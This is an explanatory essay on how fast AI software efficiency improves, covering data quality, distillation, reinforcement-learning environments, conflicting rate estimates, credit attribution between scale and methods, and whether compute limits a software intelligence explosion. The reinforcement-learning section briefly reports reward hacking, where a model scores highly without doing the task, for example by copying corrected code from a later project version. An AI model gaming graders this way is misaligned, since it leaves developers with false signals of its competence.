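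In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better training data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He says analysts subtract the contribution of compute and credit the rest to algorithms. One of his examples is Phi, a series of small Microsoft models that were trained largely on filtered and synthetic text and did well for their size. Another is Qwen 3, which he considers almost identical in design to Llama 2 but far more capable. He also points to spending on data from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

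This evidence is suggestive, and Millidge admits that he offers little detail. Qwen 3's dataset was both larger and better than Llama 2's, so that comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The revenue figures show that developers consider the data worth buying, but not how much it improves their models. Millidge therefore proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

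*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that measured the gains from data and from model recipes separately. The team took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while switching recipes over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

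That is the best direct support for Millidge so far, but Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much training compute as the largest of these runs. Small models have little room for useless text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat the same text more times. The team adds that the main value of many new model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot capture.

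The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English. Millidge defines good data as data aligned with the tasks developers care about, or "cynically: the evals". Some of the measured gain may therefore come from training data that better matches the benchmarks.

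Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the data explanation plausible but incomplete. Efficiency gains are still very rapid in some studies that exclude models that learned from synthetic data or from stronger models. Ho thinks methods whose benefits grow with compute explain part of the rest.

### Synthetic text and distillation

Models can produce enormous quantities of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is that when models train repeatedly on other models' output, they can lose the rarer features of human writing, and their text becomes more uniform. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer and discard it if it is wrong. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) notes that open-ended subjects have no such check.

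Distillation is a closely related technique in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. An early example is DistilBERT, which is based on Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and used 3% of the compute to train.

DistilBERT could be trained only after BERT, its teacher. If BERT's training took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT's took 3, and the two together took 103. If ten students of the same teacher shared its compute equally, each would account for 13 units. An analyst who counts only the student's 3 units will conclude that training became about 33 times more efficient, and will credit better methods with a saving that depended on someone else's large training run. For a company that already has the teacher, the saving is real, because it can serve users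 with a much cheaper model.

Distillation alone does not raise the highest capability available, since the student copies a model that already exists. *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes a more favourable example, in which a student one-eighth the size of a group of models kept 83% of the benefit of combining them, but even this student fell short of the full group that taught it. To surpass the teacher, a developer has to add something the teacher's outputs lack, such as new human data or a checker that rewards better answers.

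### Practice tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs little new text, but it does need tasks. An environment is the software in which a model acts, for example a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) describes the market for environments and tasks, based on accounts from 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000.

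The interviewees' greatest concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a programming task, for example, it might find the corrected code in a later version of the project. Suppliers have to revise a grader many times to prevent this. Difficulty also matters. The training algorithm learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so a model that always fails or always succeeds at a task learns nothing from it. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks as their models improve.

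Interviewees said experts were fairly easy to find, and that the main bottleneck was managing them and maintaining quality as the number of tasks grew. Some interviewees sell environments and have a commercial interest in this view, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the mix of training problems. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading developers are concentrating on using more compute for reinforcement learning, which makes a shortage of good tasks more serious.

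Spending on tasks is still small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed paying more than $1 billion for environments over a year. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment supplier, that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. At that rate, spending half of OpenAI's $19 billion on reinforcement learning would require about four million tasks, which would cost $4 billion at $1,000 each. A developer could buy fewer tasks and run more attempts at each, but the model would sooner succeed at nearly every attempt and have little left to learn from them.

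## How fast software progress is, and how it is measured

The rate of software progress is how fast the compute required for a given capability falls each year. Forecasts based on compute depend heavily on this rate. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer whose training compute stays flat still gains a factor of 9 in effective compute over two years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the two-year gain is a factor of 100.

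### Two ways to estimate the rate

One method picks a level of capability, finds the least compute that any model has needed to reach it, and tracks how quickly that minimum falls. The other fits a formula relating capability to compute and release date, then works out how much extra compute a year of better software is worth. Suppose four models have these scores on some test:

| Model | Date | Training compute | Score |
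|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | 40 |
| B (same recipe as A) | January 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | 50 |
| C | January 2025 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 40 |
| D | January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | 67 |

The first method compares A with C. Both score 40, and C used a fifth of A's compute, so software progress was 5× in a year.

The second method starts with A and B, which share a recipe. Their compute differs tenfold and their scores differ by 10 points, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. D has ten times B's compute and scores 17 points more. The extra compute accounts for 10 of those points. Better software accounts for the other 7, the same gain as using about 5 times as much compute (10^(7/10)).

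The two methods agree here because the invented scores fit the formula exactly. Real scores don't, and the second method's result is very sensitive to how many points are attributed to extra compute. If B had scored 48, a tenfold increase in compute would be worth 8 points. D would then lead B by 19 points, software would have to account for 11 of them, and the rate would be 10^(11/8), or 24× a year.

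The first method's result depends on the capability level chosen. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7× a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made the gain look smaller, because old methods could reach it with only modestly more compute than new ones. Old methods might be unable to reach a hard enough target with almost any amount of compute, and better software would then seem to explain all of the progress.

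### The published estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the second method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted standard collections of text, and added time to the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens, D, with

effective tokens = D × e^(g × years)

Here g is the yearly growth in how efficiently models use data, and a similar term covers parameters. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective tokens each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7× a year, which later work usually rounds to 3×. The original 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. According to Epoch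 AI, a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5× to 64× a year.

Newer models need a different yardstick, because they quickly reach the top of any single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models, using the approach that also underlies the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

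The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's software. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gives estimates of k, because models within a generation share a training recipe. These estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

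That slope comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20×. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

Estimating k instead from every model with a known compute figure, whatever its recipe, lowered the rate to between 2.7× and 3.5×. That range is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting a line through all of them attributes part of software's contribution to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20×, but the two rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Tracking the least compute used to reach a fixed capability gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

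Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each multiple of five points on the index, he drew a line through the successive models that reached it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his confidence in each level gave almost 60-fold a year, but he expected 20-fold for the following year.

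Epoch AI also lists a 3× estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), based on a statistical model.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, text prediction | Fitted formula | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | Models since 2023, 38 benchmarks | Fitted formula, slope from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama generations) |
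| The same, regression | As above | Fitted formula, compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | As above | Least compute at fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (across capability bands) |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025, Intelligence Index | Least compute at fixed capability | 16× (median) | 2× to 30,000× (across capability levels) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Language models, mostly pre-training | Fitted formula | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
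| Anson Ho (February 2026) | All training, including post-training | Personal judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Software progress can also be estimated from the price of reaching a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues that used this method. After limiting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a gain of about 3× a year. This measures the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. The same essay quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

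The last row of the table is an estimate by Ho, the lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers. He thinks it is probably not a coincidence that such different approaches all allow for rapid progress, but he calls the evidence shoddy and admits that his number might change from day to day. His interval is wide enough to outweigh most other uncertainties in a forecast. Compounded over two years, it runs from a 4-fold to a 2,500-fold gain in effective compute.

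### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Two OpenAI models allow a simpler comparison, because they used about the same amount of training compute five years apart. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the pre-training formula. The other is gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of its larger sibling at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and says the small model needed almost ten times fewer. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary training, so at an assumed 40% utilisation the small model used

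210,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP

GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, the set of exam questions. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b scored 85.3%.

Converting that gain into a yearly rate requires an estimate of how much compute GPT-3's recipe would have needed to score 85%. GPT-4 gives a rough minimum. It scored about 86% with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, some 67 times as much as GPT-3, and it also had better software, so GPT-3's recipe would have needed more. A 67-fold saving over 5.2 years is 2.2× a year. Epoch AI estimated 2× to 5× a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The upper figure would mean that GPT-3's recipe needed about 4,300 times the compute GPT-3 used.

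Some of this saving was offset by compute used elsewhere. OpenAI gives the chip-hours in its account of pre-training, so the total may leave out reinforcement learning. The score drops to 80.4% at the lowest reasoning setting, so about five points came from longer answers, which users pay for. The model writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME mathematics problem.

### Why the estimates vary so much

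Few developers disclose training compute, so each estimate rests on a small number of models. In Scher's main analysis, the line for each capability level is based on two to eight models. When two similar models come out close together, a small difference in efficiency turns into an enormous yearly rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, by the estimate that Ho and colleagues (2025) used, needed roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had better software than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

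One reader of Scher's post made a similar objection to two models in his data, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, so the reader withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought the method unreliable because it could give both 2× and 30,000×. The median is fairly robust to such outliers, which is a good reason to prefer it to the 60× in the title.

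Fitting a formula to many models avoids that problem but needs a stronger assumption. In the 2024 formula, software quality depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods and data in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most data, the fit attributes gains from software to data and underestimates software progress. But a laboratory with excellent software may be able to beat its rivals with a smaller run, in which case the fit underestimates the benefit of large runs and overestimates software progress.

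The effect can be large. Whitfill simulated a world where data efficiency truly grew 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

Experiments that hold the software fixed suggest that the estimate of 3× a year may be too high. The exponent that describes how quickly more data reduces the loss was about 0.37 in the Chinchilla experiments, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit. They divide by this exponent to estimate the growth rate, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would shrink to 3^(1/9)×, or growth of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many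 reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. But Ho has called the objection potentially devastating.

Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which researchers choose both the compute and the software. The experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, described in the previous section, comes close. Its savings from newer data and newer recipes multiply to 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year. The models were tiny and had no reinforcement learning, so the result may have little bearing on the frontier, but it is a good reason to take rates below 3× seriously.

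By contrast, incomplete coverage of post-training, which is everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, makes these estimates too low. The 2024 estimate leaves it out and the others capture only part of it, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The available figures for its contribution are rough. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has informally estimated a gain of 3× a year from post-training, without explaining its method.

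Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks that analysts use. To check, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on recent benchmarks that major developers had reported with their scores on ones the developers had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. At the paper's average slope, that is equivalent to about doubling training compute, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test would also miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups. Ho thinks benchmark tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast software progress.

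### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability after some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute, due to better software. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, which requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires results from training runs nobody has done, such as one using a 2023 recipe with 2026's compute. Researchers usually estimate those results by training small models with the old recipe and extrapolating.

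Catch-up is probably faster. A follower knows that the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can learn from the leader's model through distillation. Large savings are also possible without distillation. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about these estimates, compares three families of models and finds a saving of more than tenfold on one benchmark without it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 analysis, which makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, where a company has no stronger model to copy. Scher kept them in, which makes sense for measuring catch-up, since a follower can learn from existing models.

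Catching up also looks easier when the leading model was trained inefficiently. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. The models came out about five months apart, so the ratio of chip-hours alone would imply that training efficiency improves more than 300× a year. Much of the gap probably reflects Meta's choice of a dense model rather than five months of algorithmic progress. Scher's critic therefore suggested separate estimates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The second estimate is hard to make because the developers of those models rarely disclose their compute.

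Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to the compute requirement falling by a factor of roughly 40 a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and Scher notes that it costs more to run despite being smaller, so the reduction in training compute came with a higher cost per answer.

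Scher's and his critic's forecasts were closer than their argument suggested. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Both forecasts were of catch-up, which is relevant to how soon smaller companies can reproduce today's best models. Forecasting the arrival of general AI requires the frontier rate instead. The fitted estimates of 3× to 6× are a better starting point for that than 16× or 60×, although Whitfill's objection applies to them and they mostly omit post-training.

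Even Ho's estimate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how little some model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's software would be nearly a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a large gain.

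## How the credit divides between scale and methods

Developers usually increase compute and change their methods at the same time, and some of the resulting gain may depend on having both. This makes it hard to say how much of past progress came from scale (more compute, larger models and more data) and how much from methods. It may also partly explain why estimates of software progress are so high. If a method saves more compute in larger runs, its measured benefit grows as runs grow, even without new methods.

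### Sharing out a joint gain

Suppose more compute alone raises a model's score by 6 points, new methods alone raise it by 2, and both together raise it by 12. The separate gains add up to 8, so the other 4 points come from the interaction between compute and methods.

Analysts often divide such a gain using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing what several players earn together. They add the factors one at a time in every possible order and credit each factor with the average gain it brings.

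| Order | Compute adds | Methods add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 6 | 6 |
| Methods first | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

Compute gets 8 points and methods get 4. Each share is the factor's separate gain plus half of the 4-point interaction. The equal split is a convention that no measurement could prove right. Someone could agree about every score and still assign the whole interaction to compute, on the grounds that the new methods were worth little without it.

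A factor's Shapley share also differs from what a developer would lose by going without that factor. The developer would lose 10 of the 12 points without the extra compute and 6 without the new methods.

### The attribution studies

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied this rule to ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. A full comparison needs results that nobody has, such as the accuracy of a 2012 design trained with the compute available a decade later. They therefore fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, and used it to estimate the missing results. In most comparisons between two models, methods accounted for 25% to 70% of the gain. The newer methods mainly reduced the amount of compute needed and did not clearly reduce the number of images needed.

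In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues credited 60% to 95% of the gains in language models to scale and 5% to 40% to methods.

| Comparison | Task | Scale | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | Images | 29% | 71% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | Images | 58% | 42% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | Images | 75% | 25% |
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | Text | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | Text | 79% | 21% |
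| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | Text | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | Text | 95% | 5% |

The shares depend heavily on which two models one compares. GPT-2 came out only about a year after the Transformer model in the last row but was much larger, so scale gets nearly all the credit. Scale generally gets more credit in later comparisons, which Ho and colleagues attribute mainly to faster growth in spending on compute. They found no sign that improvement in methods had slowed.

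The step from the LSTM to the Transformer shows a weakness in this approach. The LSTM is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It retains older information better than simpler RNNs. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, relates the tokens in a passage directly to one another. In Ho and colleagues' formula, methods improve only with the date, so this change of design counts as two years of average progress. When they added a separate term for the Transformer, they estimated its benefit as equivalent to about 7 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3 to 46 times.

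A simpler calculation gives methods a larger share of the credit. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth and methods for 42%. But they got the 22,000-fold figure by compounding a yearly rate, and they did not observe a compute saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

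Both studies predate reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also left out post-training and could not separate better data from better use of the same data. Their range of 60% to 95% therefore applies to how language models got better at predicting text up to 2023, and is weak evidence of how later models learned to solve hard mathematics problems or complete long programming tasks.

### Innovations that help more at scale

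Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05.

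The savings were even smaller in combination. The separate effects of four changes multiply to a 3.4-fold saving, but a model without any of the four needed only 1.3 times as much compute. This is probably because components work best with others of their own generation. An old component in a modern model can do worse than it did in the model it came from, so testing innovations one at a time exaggerates their combined effect. Even after including estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenisation and mixtures of experts, the team could account for only about a 60-fold gain since the LSTM.

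The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. By contrast, the gap between modern Transformers and ones with 2017-style components hardly changed with scale.

A widening gap is what one would expect if the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose that loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−a) for LSTMs and C^(−b) for Transformers, with b larger than a. The factor by which an LSTM needs more compute than a Transformer is then proportional to

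C^(b/a − 1)

where C is the Transformer's compute. If the exponents were equal, this factor would be the same at every scale. An innovation whose benefit grows in this way is scale-dependent.

The team identified one other strongly scale-dependent change, the switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. They calculated the gain from the formulas, without new training runs. The two recipes perform about equally well at moderate compute, but Chinchilla's is increasingly better in larger runs, and at 2 × 10^23 FLOP it reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly 10. This improvement involved hardly any design, and because it corrects a mistake, developers can make it only once.

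In the November 2025 version of the paper, all the changes since the LSTM together give a 21,400-fold gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and these two changes account for 91% of it on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues studied, the total gain is 6,930-fold, about a third of their estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data and many small innovations could account for the difference.

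### How far the result is extrapolated

The size of these totals depends on a very long extrapolation. A power law through the two measured gaps has an exponent of

log(26/6.3) / log(3 × 10^16 / 10^15) = 0.42

and for a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP it gives a gain of

26 × (10^23 / (3 × 10^16))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

The two measurements differ by a factor of 30 in compute, and the prediction is for a run 3.3 million times larger than the bigger one. Nobody is likely to test it directly, because training an LSTM with 14,000 times as much compute would take 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times what xAI used to train Grok 4.

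The prediction is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, summarises the larger measurement as a 28-fold gain at about 10^17 FLOP. Using that as the second point lowers the predicted gain at 10^23 FLOP from 14,000-fold to about 2,500-fold. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to many more than two points, but all the points came from models of the same small sizes.

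Poor tuning of the LSTMs could also have widened the gap. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, whereas the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout, a safeguard against memorisation, made a large difference to one small LSTM, lowering its loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If the larger LSTMs were further from their best settings than the smaller ones, part of the apparent scale dependence would be an artefact of tuning, as the team acknowledges.

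The team's curves imply that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 91 at the compute levels of 2017. An earlier outside study provides a rough check at intermediate scale, putting the saving at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. That range supports a gain well above the 6-fold one measured in the smallest models, but it suggests that the curves may be somewhat too steep. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a figure in the thousands.

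### What is left when compute stays fixed

When a method's savings depend on scale, growth in compute alone can appear as software progress, and the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose that developers discover nothing new and keep using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer while their compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It would not rise at all compared with an ordinary dense Transformer, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts model has a constant twofold saving over it.

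Forethought uses the paper's results to estimate how much progress would have been possible without larger runs. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain falls to 155-fold. (At one point the paper reports only a 20-fold gain at that scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain it reports for smaller runs.) The remaining factor of about 138 appears only when better methods are combined with more compute. This is an interaction in Shapley's terms, and on a logarithmic scale it accounts for half of what looked like a gain from methods alone.

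This may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20. The studies disagree widely about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute. If it does, mixture of experts could help explain the improvement from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which the switch from LSTMs cannot explain because both models are Transformers.

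Scale can also reduce an innovation's value. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. This finding would weaken the case that better data drove progress at the frontier.

It is less clear whether the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on scale. Small models tend to stop improving at a lower level than large ones, which suggests that it does. But nobody has published a curve linking reinforcement learning's compute savings to the size of the run, and Forethought considers the question deeply uncertain.

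If most gains depend on scale, companies with large compute budgets benefit more from the same published idea than companies with small ones. A legal cap on the size of training runs would also slow software progress more than we would expect if we assumed a constant yearly rate, because some methods only help in runs larger than the cap allows.

### Compute for finding new methods

The attribution studies count only the compute that went into each finished model, so they credit the contribution of experimental compute to better methods. How much experimental compute a discovery needs depends on whether small tests reveal which methods will work in large models. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab studied this question, and team member Henry Josephson described the results in Epoch AI's newsletter in May 2025. The team separated innovations that help at any scale from "compute-dependent"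 ones, which do little for small models or even harm them.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, is an example of a method that became valuable as models grew. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, and its advantages were not obvious. Developers later used it in large models such as Google's PaLM.

In the team's experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three innovations that help at any scale reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of 3.5. For compute-dependent innovations, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, the team relied on published estimates of a reduction by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson suggests that these compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

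That figure is tentative because the experiments used only one model size and could not show how any benefit changes with scale. The team also classified innovations partly by whether they appeared only in large models. The 3.5-fold saving includes FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as saving time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so the two studies may be measuring slightly different things.

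Tom Davidson, who studies the possible acceleration of AI research, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also pointed out that software progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now mean one on hundreds of H100 chips. That is small beside a frontier run, but most researchers could not have run it a few years ago, and those outside large companies still cannot.

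Gundlach and colleagues' own measurements partly support Davidson. Even at about 10^15 FLOP, a Transformer with 2017-style components was 4.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, a bigger gain than any other single change they tested. A researcher with very little compute could have seen that the Transformer was promising, though not how much compute it would eventually save. Other innovations would have failed a small-scale test. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which a miniature Transformer for images did badly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network, although Transformers later became leading image classifiers.

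Bigger experiments can therefore make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and no one would miss a gap that large. On this view, extra compute partly makes up for a lack of judgement about which ideas to pursue.

### Can research labour replace compute?

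Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula, here with equal weights for the two inputs, is

research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Suppose that labour and compute both start at 1, and research labour then grows a thousandfold while compute for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Research output |
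|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 266 times as much |

When σ is close to zero, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double output if the number of chips stayed the same. When σ is above 1, adding researchers can raise output without such a limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research and got opposite results from two models. Labour and compute are strong substitutes in their baseline model, but σ is approximately zero in an alternative model that accounts for the growing compute needs of frontier-scale experiments.

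The same history can support both answers because it is unclear how to count experimental compute. Suppose that a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. The company then has ten times as many FLOP for experiments, but it can run no more tests than before if each test is a fixed fraction of the largest run's size. If research continues to advance, compute looks plentiful when measured in FLOP and scarce when measured in these tests.

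Companies probably work somewhere between these extremes. Scaling laws let researchers predict some results from much smaller runs, but Khatri and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods can change as compute grows, so some tests have to be fairly large. The estimates are also fragile because, as Whitfill and Wu warn, data on research compute and wages are limited.

### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

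The value of σ matters most if AI systems take over research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would find better methods, the improved systems would find still better ones, and capability would rise rapidly without new chips.

As a simplified example, suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on its existing machines. Suppose also that doubling all research inputs would eventually produce 1.5 doublings of software efficiency, a 2.8-fold increase. If AI researchers were the only input that mattered, one doubling of efficiency would lead to 1.5 more, then 2.25 more, and progress would accelerate.

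If σ is 1, compute for experiments has a weight of two-thirds in research, and that compute stays fixed, then doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by only 26% (2^(1/3)). One doubling of efficiency leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, adding up to one further doubling in total. If σ were close to zero, the first doubling would lead to almost no further gains.

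People who expect the explosion can reply that later AI researchers would be better as well as more numerous. A system with excellent judgement might choose more informative experiments, or learn more from each one, and so need less compute per discovery. The example leaves this out, and it also assumes that better software cuts the compute needed to run research AI as much as it cuts the compute needed to train models, which may not be true.

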